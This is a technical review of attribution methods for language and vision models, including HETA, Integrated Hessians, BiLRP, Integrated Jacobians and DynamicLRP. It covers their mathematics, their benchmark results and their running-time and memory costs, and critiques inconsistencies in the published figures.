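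The scores don't sum to a change in output either. Because the gates sum to 1, the total is a weighted average of the tokens' values of $\beta S_i + \gamma I_i$. If every token has zero curvature and a divergence of 0.5, the total is 0.25 whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand. Pramanik and colleagues claim only approximate additivity, and only when interactions between tokens are negligible.

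Those interactions are the usual reason for computing second derivatives, but HETA's curvature term leaves them out. For $x_1x_2$, with each factor as a token, the second derivative with respect to either factor alone is zero, so both tokens have $S_i = 0$ even though the whole function is an interaction. The theoretical appendix defines curvature to include the entries that link a token to the others, but the published algorithm doesn't use that definition. HETA computes those entries as part of the Hessian-vector product for token $i$ and then discards them, although it could use them to estimate pair scores.

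The curvature term also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling all the embeddings and adjusting the next layer to compensate would leave the model's predictions unchanged but reduce $S_i$ to a quarter of its value. So in HETA, a $\beta$ of 0.5 can give curvature a large weight in one model and a small one in another. IG avoids this dependence on scale because it multiplies each derivative by the distance from the baseline.

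The paper includes a theorem that HETA has a smaller reconstruction error than gradients or masking alone. The proof takes an upper bound on the error of the simpler methods and subtracts the size of the terms that HETA adds. With a large enough $\beta$, this bound is negative, which is impossible for an absolute error, so the support for HETA comes from its experiments rather than this theorem.

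### Curvature in a saturated region

Pramanik and colleagues use saturation to motivate the Hessian. Their example is SoftPlus, $f(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, whose gradient is close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative.

However, the second derivative is close to zero there too. The first derivative of SoftPlus is the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ and the second is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is always smaller. At $z = -10$, both are about 0.000045. Moving from −10 to 2 raises the output by 2.127. A first-order estimate at −10 gives a rise of 0.0005, and adding the second-order term raises the estimate to only 0.0038. IG between the two points gives the full 2.127.

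The paper supports the argument with a Taylor expansion in which the second-order term accounts for all the change left after the first-order term. But that expansion uses the Hessian at an unknown point between the start and the end, whereas HETA computes it at the input. IH averages over the path, so it can capture curvature away from the input.

A second example uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(0, 0)$, where the gradient is zero and so is the Hessian. With the baseline $(-1, -1)$, the output is zero at both the input and the baseline, so there is no change to attribute, yet the paper also counts IG's zero attributions as a failure. For the input $(2.1, 0)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG correctly attributes the whole output of 0.1 to $x_1$.

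Curvature helps where the gradient vanishes at a peak or trough, as with $-x^2$ at zero. But in saturated regions, any advantage HETA has over the gradient must come mainly from masking, which makes a large change to the input and measures the result.

### Results on four language models

Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine methods, including IG and attention rollout but not IH or any form of LRP. They don't state which baseline or how many steps they used for IG. Both choices strongly affected IG's results in earlier tests.

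The main measure, Soft-NC, is a version of comprehensiveness that perturbs tokens in proportion to their scores instead of deleting them outright. In LongRA, one of the three datasets, distracting sentences separate two related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo".

They also built 2,000 passages that each join an irrelevant story excerpt to a science text containing the answer to a question. The Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA) score is the attribution on the relevant words of the science text minus the attribution on the story. Higher is better for both measures. ReAgent, an existing method for language models, doesn't use their internal layers.

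| Model | LongRA, Soft-NC: IG | ReAgent | HETA | DSA: IG | ReAgent | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 1.87 | 1.68 | 10.3 | −0.34 | 3.60 | 4.80 |
| Phi-3 14B | 1.95 | 1.66 | 10.8 | −0.41 | 3.35 | 4.25 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 0.13 | 1.55 | 9.9 | −0.28 | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.20 | 1.66 | 10.1 | −0.31 | 3.50 | 4.65 |

HETA also came first on the other two datasets, though its lead was smaller on WikiBio, where it scored between 3.70 and 4.20.

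HETA's published DSA scores range from 4.25 to 5.10, but under the published definition the score can't exceed 1, because the attributions in a passage sum to 1 before DSA is calculated. On LLaMA, IG has a Soft-NC of exactly 0.13 on all three datasets, and each of three other methods also repeats a single value across the datasets. These repeats would be unlikely in separate measurements.

Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, chose the relevant words, although the table caption calls them "human-annotated". The labels are probably still good. Two human experts checked 200 passages and found that 93% of the chosen tokens were correct and that the models had chosen 88% of the tokens they should have. A bigger weakness is that the science text always comes second, next to the question, so a method that favours recent words would have an advantage.

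HETA's lead is much smaller in an ordinary deletion test on GPT-J and LongRA, where HETA scored 0.60, IG 0.52 and GiLOT, another method for generative models, 0.59. The standard deviations were below 0.04, so HETA was probably somewhat better than IG but not measurably better than GiLOT. This smaller lead is easier to believe than the fivefold lead in Soft-NC.

### How much the Hessian contributes

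The clearest ablation removes one part of HETA at a time and reports results on three tests, averaged over the four models. The first test copies value vectors from a text containing the evidence into a distracting text, then checks whether any of the five highest-ranked tokens belongs to the evidence. The second, a deletion test, replaces the answer with a plausible alternative. The third measures overlap with the labelled words.

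| Version | Evidence in top five | Deletion with replaced answer | Overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Without curvature | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Without the gate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ReAgent | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| IG | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Removing the Hessian reduces HETA's performance the least on all three measures, and HETA without it still outperforms every competing method. Most of HETA's lead over IG therefore comes from the attention gate and from masking tokens one by one, neither of which needs second derivatives.

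Curvature still seems to help. When Pramanik and colleagues replaced it with squared gradients, the deletion score on GPT-J fell from 0.61 to 0.52. But they also allow the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian, which uses only first derivatives of the network, and they don't say which experiments used it.

The paper makes a stronger claim elsewhere, that removing curvature lowers Soft-NC from 9.78 to 3.12 or 2.23. Both comparisons also remove a second component, so they don't isolate the Hessian's effect. The 9.78 is supposed to be HETA's average over all datasets on GPT-J, but its scores in the main results average 7.77.

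### Why similarity scores are easier to split into pairs

Search engines and similar systems often use a network to turn each text into one embedding and then compare two texts by the dot product of their embeddings:

$$s(a, b) = \sum_{m=1}^{h} e_m(a)\, e_m(b).$$

Here $e_m$ is the $m$-th of $h$ embedding dimensions. Every term multiplies something from one text by something from the other, so pairs are the natural unit of explanation. The second derivative for a feature of $a$ and a feature of $b$ is

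$$\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial a_i\,\partial b_j} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \frac{\partial e_m(a)}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial e_m(b)}{\partial b_j},$$

because neither embedding depends on the other text. The right-hand side contains only first derivatives. A program can compute one table of them for each text, multiply the two tables, and reuse a text's table whenever that text appears in another comparison. In a classifier, the words pass through the same layers and mix there, so their joint effect doesn't split into two factors and IH needs true second derivatives.

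The simplification covers only pairs with one word from each text, so it gives no score for how "not" and "good" interact within the same sentence.

### Multiplying two relevance passes

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* introduced BiLRP, which uses LRP relevances in place of the derivatives. It runs LRP once for every embedding dimension of each text and combines the results:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im}(a)\,R_{jm}(b),$$

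where $R_{im}(a)$ is the relevance of word $i$ for dimension $m$ of the embedding.

Take two texts of two words each, with the embeddings $(2, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, so that their similarity is $6 - 1 = 5$. Suppose that LRP divides the two dimensions of the first embedding into $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and those of the second into $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The pair scores are then:

| | Second text, word 1 | Second text, word 2 |
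|---|---|---|
| First text, word 1 | $1.5 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) = 2.5$ | $1.5 \times 2 + (-1) \times 0 = 3$ |
| First text, word 2 | $0.5 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1.5$ | $0.5 \times 2 + 2 \times 0 = 1$ |

They sum to 5. The sum over all pairs always equals the dot product if LRP conserves relevance in each dimension. The paper proves conservation for ReLU networks without biases.

With the ε-rule in such a network, BiLRP is the same as Hessian × Product, which multiplies each second derivative by its two features. These scores don't equal those of IH, although the paper describes Hessian × Product as a reduction of IH. In these networks, the second derivative with respect to one feature from each text is constant along IH's path from a zero baseline, so each of the two IH entries for that pair is a quarter of the Hessian × Product score. The other half of the similarity goes to entries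 within a single text, just as part of $x_1x_2$ goes to entries other than those for the pair.

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) extended BiLRP to Transformers in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*. They used the rules of Ali and colleagues, which freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors, and a conserving rule for GELU. These rules restored conservation except for the relevance absorbed by the biases.

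To test the pair scores, they fine-tuned BERT to count the nouns that two sentences have in common, so that the correct pairs were known. The average cosine similarity between the scores and the correct pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. Multiplying the token embeddings, which uses no derivatives, gave 0.67, so in this test second derivatives beat that baseline only when combined with the LRP rules. The correct pairs are only an approximate reference, because the network's counts had a correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, and it may have learned a partly different method.

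The pair scores also revealed a weakness in an ordinary BERT that averages its token vectors. Across the test set of a standard similarity benchmark, the largest positive contribution came from matching the two texts' end markers. That contribution was much smaller in a model trained specifically for similarity.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller and colleagues generalise IG instead. A Jacobian is the table of first derivatives of all embedding dimensions with respect to all inputs. They average it along a straight path from a reference text to each of the two real texts, which gives $J_a$ and $J_b$, and define the pair scores as

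$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r_i)\,\big(J_a^\top J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b_j - r'_j),$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the reference inputs. As the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out, BiLRP has the same form, a product of two Jacobian-like matrices, but builds them with propagation rules instead of averaging.

Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once for each text shows what the scores add up to:

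$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = s(a, b) - s(r, b) - s(a, r') + s(r, r').$$

This is the joint effect of the two texts, calculated with the same combination of four outputs that isolated the interaction in the attention step. If the two inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the function is $x_1x_2$, the pair gets the full score of 1 at $(1,1)$. IH gives the pair only ½ because it moves both features along one shared path.

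The joint effect can be very different from the similarity. With the embeddings $(2, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ from before and a reference embedding of $(1, 0)$ for both texts, the similarity is 5, but the joint effect is $5 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 1$. The two always match if both reference embeddings are zero.

Möller and colleagues enforce this by subtracting the reference's embedding from every other embedding and replacing cosine similarity with the dot product. The model then needs fine-tuning, so the method explains a modified model. The best model's correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9 on a scale up to 100.

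Attributing this model's score to the token vectors in its ninth layer with 50 integration steps left an error of about 0.005 in the sum. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps for a similar error, and the scores for earlier layers hadn't begun to converge after 2,500. By the seventh layer, each vector already contains information from neighbouring words, so the scores for these later layers don't belong strictly to single words. A model based on RoBERTa converged more readily, with an error of about 0.01 for the input words themselves after 2,500 steps.

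Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, 2024) applied the method to CLIP, which compares images with captions. They left the model unchanged and assumed that the three terms involving a reference input (a black image or a row of padding tokens) are close to zero, so the pair scores sum only approximately to the similarity.

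An evaluation on about 3,500 image-caption pairs from the COCO dataset tested whether the image patch with the highest score for the words naming an object lay inside that object's box. With OpenAI's CLIP model, it did in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method. Both figures are for vectors near the end of the two networks.

The score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between a word and a different object in the same image was negative in 65.6%. CLIP apparently lowers the similarity for many mismatches. A heatmap for the whole caption couldn't show this, because it adds each patch's positive and negative scores together.

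Deletion tests produce unnatural inputs, so the researchers also tried replacing one object in a caption with another plausible one. In a set of 100 hand-checked pairs, this lowered the score between the object's words and its image region 95.2% of the time. Neither this study nor the one by Vasileiou and Eberle compared integrated Jacobians with BiLRP, so it's unknown which gives better pair scores on the same model.

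### Groups of words

Integrated Directional Gradients (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) scores whole phrases, which it takes from a sentence's grammatical structure. It follows the same straight path as IG but measures how the output changes when all the words in a phrase move together, which requires only first derivatives. This rate of change is the sum of the contributions of the phrase's words, so it measures the phrase's importance but does not separate the words' joint effect from their individual effects.

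## Running time, memory and programming effort compared

Scores for pairs of words take far more computation than scores for single words. In a BERT-base classifier, each token's embedding has 768 numbers, so the input for a 128-token text consists of 98,304 numbers.

### Counting the passes

LRP needs one forward pass and one modified backward pass, while IG with 50 steps needs 50 forward passes and 50 ordinary backward passes. The points on IG's path don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process many of them in one batch, which shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

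IH needs second derivatives. The full Hessian at a single point has 98,304² entries, about 9.7 billion, which would fill 39 GB at four bytes each. Hessian-vector products give the token-pair scores without computing each entry separately. Let $\Delta_t$ be a vector that contains token $t$'s difference from the baseline and zeros elsewhere. The product $H\Delta_t$ has one entry for each of the 98,304 inputs, which sums that input's second derivatives with token $t$'s inputs, weighted by token $t$'s difference from the baseline. Multiplying each entry by that input's difference from the baseline and summing within each token gives one column of the 128 × 128 matrix of token pairs. The whole matrix takes 128 products per point, or 6,400 at 50 points.

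A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass if the program skips the gradients of the weights. Once the gradient at a point is available, each Hessian-vector product takes about two forward passes' worth. These rules of thumb put all the methods on one scale:

| Method | Scores | Calculation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 128 tokens | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
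| IG, 50 steps | 128 tokens | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 |
| Masking each token | 128 tokens | 129 forward | 129 |
| Masking each token and each pair | 8,128 pairs | 8,257 forward | 8,257 |
| IH, 50 points | 8,128 pairs, 128 main effects | 50 gradients, 6,400 Hessian-vector products | 12,900 |

IH takes about 129 times as much computation as IG and about 6,450 times as much as LRP. The 12 blocks of BERT-base contain 85 million weights, and one forward pass over 128 tokens takes about 22 billion operations. On a GPU that sustains 20 trillion operations per second, LRP would take 2 milliseconds, IG 0.1 seconds and IH 14 seconds. Any of these is acceptable for a single review. For 10,000 reviews, the times would be 22 seconds, 18 minutes and 39 hours.

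Masking every pair takes less compute than IH for a text this short, and it needs no derivatives. Jumelet and Zuidema found that removing both words recovered syntactic structure better than IH did. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, while the number of Hessian-vector products grows linearly. The two methods need the same amount of compute at about 200 tokens. At 512 tokens, masking takes 131,329 forward passes and IH takes the equivalent of 51,300.

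Someone who only wants to know which words interact with "not" can compute a single column of the matrix. That takes one Hessian-vector product per point, equivalent to 200 forward passes in total, which is twice as much computation as IG.

Each output token in generated text needs its own explanation, so the number of backward passes grows in proportion to the length of the text. Explaining a 100-token answer takes 100 backward passes with LRP and 5,000 with IG.

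### One integral instead of two

IH doesn't need a two-dimensional grid of points, because its two path variables occur only as the product $u = \alpha\beta$. For a fixed $\beta$, $\alpha = u/\beta$ and $d\alpha = du/\beta$. At a given $u$, $\beta$ can take any value from $u$ to 1, so for any function $g$

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 g(\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta = \int_0^1 g(u) \left(\int_u^1 \frac{d\beta}{\beta}\right) du = \int_0^1 g(u)\,(-\ln u)\,du.$$

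With $g$ and $H$ now standing for the gradient and the Hessian at the fraction $u$, the score for tokens $s$ and $t$ becomes

$$\Gamma_{st} = \int_0^1 (-u \ln u)\; \Delta_s^\top H(u)\, \Delta_t \, du \;+\; \delta_{st} \int_0^1 (-\ln u)\; \Delta_t^\top g(u)\, du.$$

The second integral appears only in main effects. Its weight becomes infinite at the baseline, so a program should not place an integration point there. The program can also skip this integral and get the main effect by subtracting the token's interactions from its IG attribution.

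Janizek and colleagues used 256 points for DistilBERT. A 16 × 16 grid has that many points but only 97 different values of $\alpha\beta$, so a program that doesn't reuse results computes many of the same second derivatives several times. Their formula for averaging over many baselines avoids the grid by sampling $u$ as the product of two uniform random numbers. This product has density $-\ln u$, so the formula gives a random estimate of the single integral.

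Well-placed points do better than either. For the weight $-u \ln u$, the best single point is $u = 4/9$, which takes the total weight of ¼. In the attention step calculated by hand, the exact interaction is 0.256. This point gives 0.259, while the two-by-two grid of right endpoints gave 0.528. Two points chosen the same way give a result correct to three decimal places. Real networks need more points because their second derivatives vary much more along the path.

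Janizek and colleagues recommend roughly 50 to 300 samples, but warn that larger models and inputs with more dimensions generally need more. They also prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed for a network with one SoftPlus layer. The bound is proportional to the number of features and to the square of the SoftPlus's sharpness $\beta$, and it doubles when the tolerated error is halved. With 300 samples, the 128-token text would need 38,400 Hessian-vector products.

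### Timings for second-order methods

Janizek and colleagues timed how long IH and existing methods took to compute all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs. They used feed-forward networks with five layers of 128 units and 5, 50 or 500 input features. With few features, IH was slower than the existing methods. As the number of features grew, it became faster than all of them except the plain Hessian at the input. This agrees with the count above, since most of the other methods run the network separately for every pair.

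The Shapley interaction index was the slowest. Even a version that used only 200 random samples didn't finish with 500 features, and Janizek and colleagues estimated that it would have taken 1,000 hours. Most of that time was probably overhead, because so many small calculations are hard to run in parallel. With four network outputs per sample, the test requires about 100 billion forward passes, but each takes only about 130,000 multiplications, so a GPU of the time working at full speed could have done the arithmetic in under an hour.

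For large language models, the only timings are those for HETA, which combines second derivatives with masking and attention but doesn't score pairs. Pramanik and colleagues measured the time for 1,000 examples with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on one A100 GPU. They tried three ways of saving work on the Hessian:

- The low-rank version keeps only 64 directions from each token's block of second derivatives.
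- The layer version computes second derivatives in only six layers.
- The windowed version splits a long text into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens.

| Version | 512 tokens: time | Deletion score | 2,048 tokens: time | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 455 s | 0.61 | 1,230 s | 0.58 |
| Rank 64 | 330 s | 0.59 | – | – |
| Six layers | 305 s | 0.57 | – | – |
| Squared gradients, no Hessian | 240 s | 0.52 | – | – |
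| Windows | – | – | 690 s | 0.54 |
| Rank 64 and windows | – | – | 580 s | 0.55 |
| Six layers and windows | – | – | 525 s | 0.52 |

The absolute times are hard to believe. HETA masks each token in turn, so a text of 512 tokens needs 512 forward passes of about six trillion operations each. An A100 at its peak speed would take about 10 seconds for these passes alone, or about 5 if the program reused its results for the tokens before the masked one. The table gives 0.46 seconds per text for the whole computation, including the Hessian. The texts may have been much shorter than the stated length. Another table in the paper repeats the times of 455, 330 and 305 seconds for texts of 1,024 tokens, although doubling the length should roughly quadruple the work.

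The relative savings are more plausible. Splitting a text of 2,048 tokens into seven windows of 512 with 50% overlap should reduce the work to 7/16 (44%) of the original, and the measured time fell to 56%.

Not all of these shortcuts would help IH. The low-rank approximation is unnecessary for token pairs, because IH only needs the Hessian along one direction per token, $\Delta_t$. Windows would save time, but IH couldn't score two words more than 512 tokens apart, because they never share a window. Restricting the calculation to the last six layers would work if the vectors entering those layers were treated as the features, and would halve the computation in BERT-base. The scores would still add up, but relative to a baseline for those vectors, and the vectors already mix information from several words.

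### Memory and checkpointing

A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and for a large model these can take more memory than a GPU has. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some layers' results and recalculating the rest when the backward pass reaches them. In a network with 64 layers, for example, a program can store every eighth layer's results and recalculate eight layers at a time. It then holds about 16 layers' results at once instead of 64, but has to do the computation of a second forward pass.

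Achtibat and colleagues point out that LRP can use checkpointing because it works by backpropagation. It then takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In their table, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, but in their text they describe the growth as logarithmic. The square root is right for this scheme, since logarithmic growth would require recalculating the same layers repeatedly.

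IG can use checkpointing too. If it processes its points one at a time, it needs no more memory than a single gradient. Processing all 50 points in one batch stores 50 times as many intermediate results. Hessian-vector products need roughly twice the memory of a gradient, because the program must also keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass.

Achtibat and colleagues measured AttnLRP's running time and memory on LLaMA 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, for texts of 32 to 4,096 tokens. They compared it with methods that alter one token at a time, such as AtMan, but not with IG. For a text of 4,096 tokens, such a method needs 4,096 forward passes, while AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

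Altering tokens needs almost no memory beyond that for an ordinary prediction, and it could handle the full 4,096 tokens on the larger model. At that length, AttnLRP needed more than the 160 GB available on four A100 GPUs, even with checkpointing. The model's weights alone take 140 GB at 16 bits each.

The study also gives energy costs, estimated from an assumed 130 watts per GPU and $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, running all four GPUs for an hour costs about 8 cents in electricity.

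Pramanik and colleagues report much lower figures for HETA on a model of the same size, LLaMA-3.1 70B. On texts of 2,048 tokens, they give a peak of 74.5 GB for the full method and 49.7 GB with the low-rank approximation and windows. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model don't fit into that much memory at 16 bits, so they must have compressed the weights or kept some outside the GPU. They mention neither in their description of the set-up.

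### What each method demands of the program

IG is the easiest to program. It needs only the network's gradients and a way to feed in embeddings instead of words, so a new architecture requires no new code. The effort goes into choosing the baseline and checking the completeness residual.

IH needs second derivatives, which can be computed through ordinary attention code. Many models now use fused attention, which performs the whole attention step in one GPU routine and never stores the matrix of attention weights. These routines often include hand-written code for the first derivative only, and trying to compute a second derivative then produces an error. The simplest solution is to switch to ordinary attention code, which does store the weights. For BERT-base, they take only about 9 MB for a 128-token text but would take almost 10 GB for 4,096 tokens.

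Alternatively, a program can approximate the product from two ordinary gradients,

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla F(x + hv) - \nabla F(x - hv)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small number. This works with fused attention but costs about twice as much as the exact product, because each of the two gradients takes a forward and a backward pass. However, if $h$ is too small, rounding errors dominate, especially at 16-bit precision.

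LRP needs a rule for every operation in the network. Achtibat and colleagues didn't use fused attention in their benchmark because AttnLRP requires the attention weights. The gradient form of LRP that Arras and colleagues describe should remove this obstacle, because it works without access to the fused routine's internals. For AttnLRP, the program would multiply the gradients leaving the attention step by ½ for the values and by ¼ for the queries and keys. For CP-LRP, it would treat the queries and keys as constants.

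Maintaining the software takes more work. As of December 2025, AttnLRP's software supported Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and Vision Transformers, and each model needed its own modified copy of the code. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer relative of LRP that also depends on the architecture. It scores input tokens, attention heads and neurons with one forward and one backward pass, but its rules are worked out for models with one particular type of gated feed-forward layer.

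### DynamicLRP

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) try to end LRP's dependence on particular models. To compute gradients, software such as PyTorch already records every calculation in a graph of basic operations like additions and matrix products. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows this graph backwards and applies an LRP rule to each operation. New architectures mostly rearrange the same operations, so a fixed set of 47 rules covers most of them.

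LRP is difficult to implement on PyTorch's graph because the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For an addition $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP can't divide the relevance between them without their values.

DynamicLRP solves this with a placeholder that Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It works in four steps:

1. At the addition, the program stores the sum's relevance in a promise and continues down the graph without dividing it.
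2. On each branch, it searches for the nearest operation whose stored data reveal its output.
3. From there it repeats the few calculations that lead back up to the addition, which recovers $a$ and $b$.
4. It divides the relevance and applies the postponed rules to the operations it passed during the search.

Residual connections can block this procedure. The program normally processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from every route, but with a residual connection, the missing value may lie behind an operation that is itself waiting for the promise. DynamicLRP then searches ahead of the normal order.

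Searches for different promises never cover the same intermediate operations, so the extra work is at most about one more forward pass, though each promise takes up memory. ViT-B-16 has 224 promises among its 779 operations. The search paths are the same for every input, so the program can save them for later runs.

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for language, images and audio, including Mamba, which isn't a Transformer. The 47 rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were a variant of one splitting operation in Mamba. This coverage figure doesn't measure whether each rule suits its context. For instance, a multiplication can be a gate or the last step of a normalisation, and AttnLRP treats the two differently. Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the attributions on only four of the models.

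The rule the paper describes for addition can also make a negative input appear to support the result, as in the counterexample by Bach and colleagues. It divides relevance in proportion to absolute value, so inputs of 3 and −1 with a total relevance of 2 receive 1.5 and 0.5. DynamicLRP still needs tuning. On ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and set $\gamma$ to 130 for the patch-embedding layer, where Achtibat and colleagues had used 0.25. With these settings, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's deletion score.

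Speed was measured in iterations per second on consumer hardware. For the convolutional network VGG16, LRP was run with Zennit, a widely used library that assigns rules to whole layers.

| Method | ViT-B-16: speed | Peak memory | VGG16: speed | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input (ViT) or gradient (VGG) | 59.9 | 2.1 GB | 156.8 | 0.9 GB |
| AttnLRP (ViT) or Zennit (VGG) | 6.0 | 1.0 GB | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
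| DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 GB | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| IG | – | over 12 GB | – | – |

DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP on the Transformer but slower than Zennit on VGG16, and it used more memory than either. The extra memory and the slower run on VGG16 seem acceptable because DynamicLRP doesn't require writing code for each model.

The table also shows that counting passes understates LRP's running time. On ViT-B-16, both LRP programs were 6 to 10 times slower than Gradient × Input, although all three use one forward and one backward pass. This is partly because the γ-rule has to process positive and negative contributions separately. The gradient form of the ε-rule should avoid most of this overhead.

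The table gives no speed for IG because it ran out of GPU memory, probably from processing all its points in one batch. Computing 50 gradients one at a time, at the speed of Gradient × Input, would take about 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.17 for AttnLRP and 0.10 for DynamicLRP. LRP would therefore be about five to eight times faster than IG on this model, rather than 50 times.
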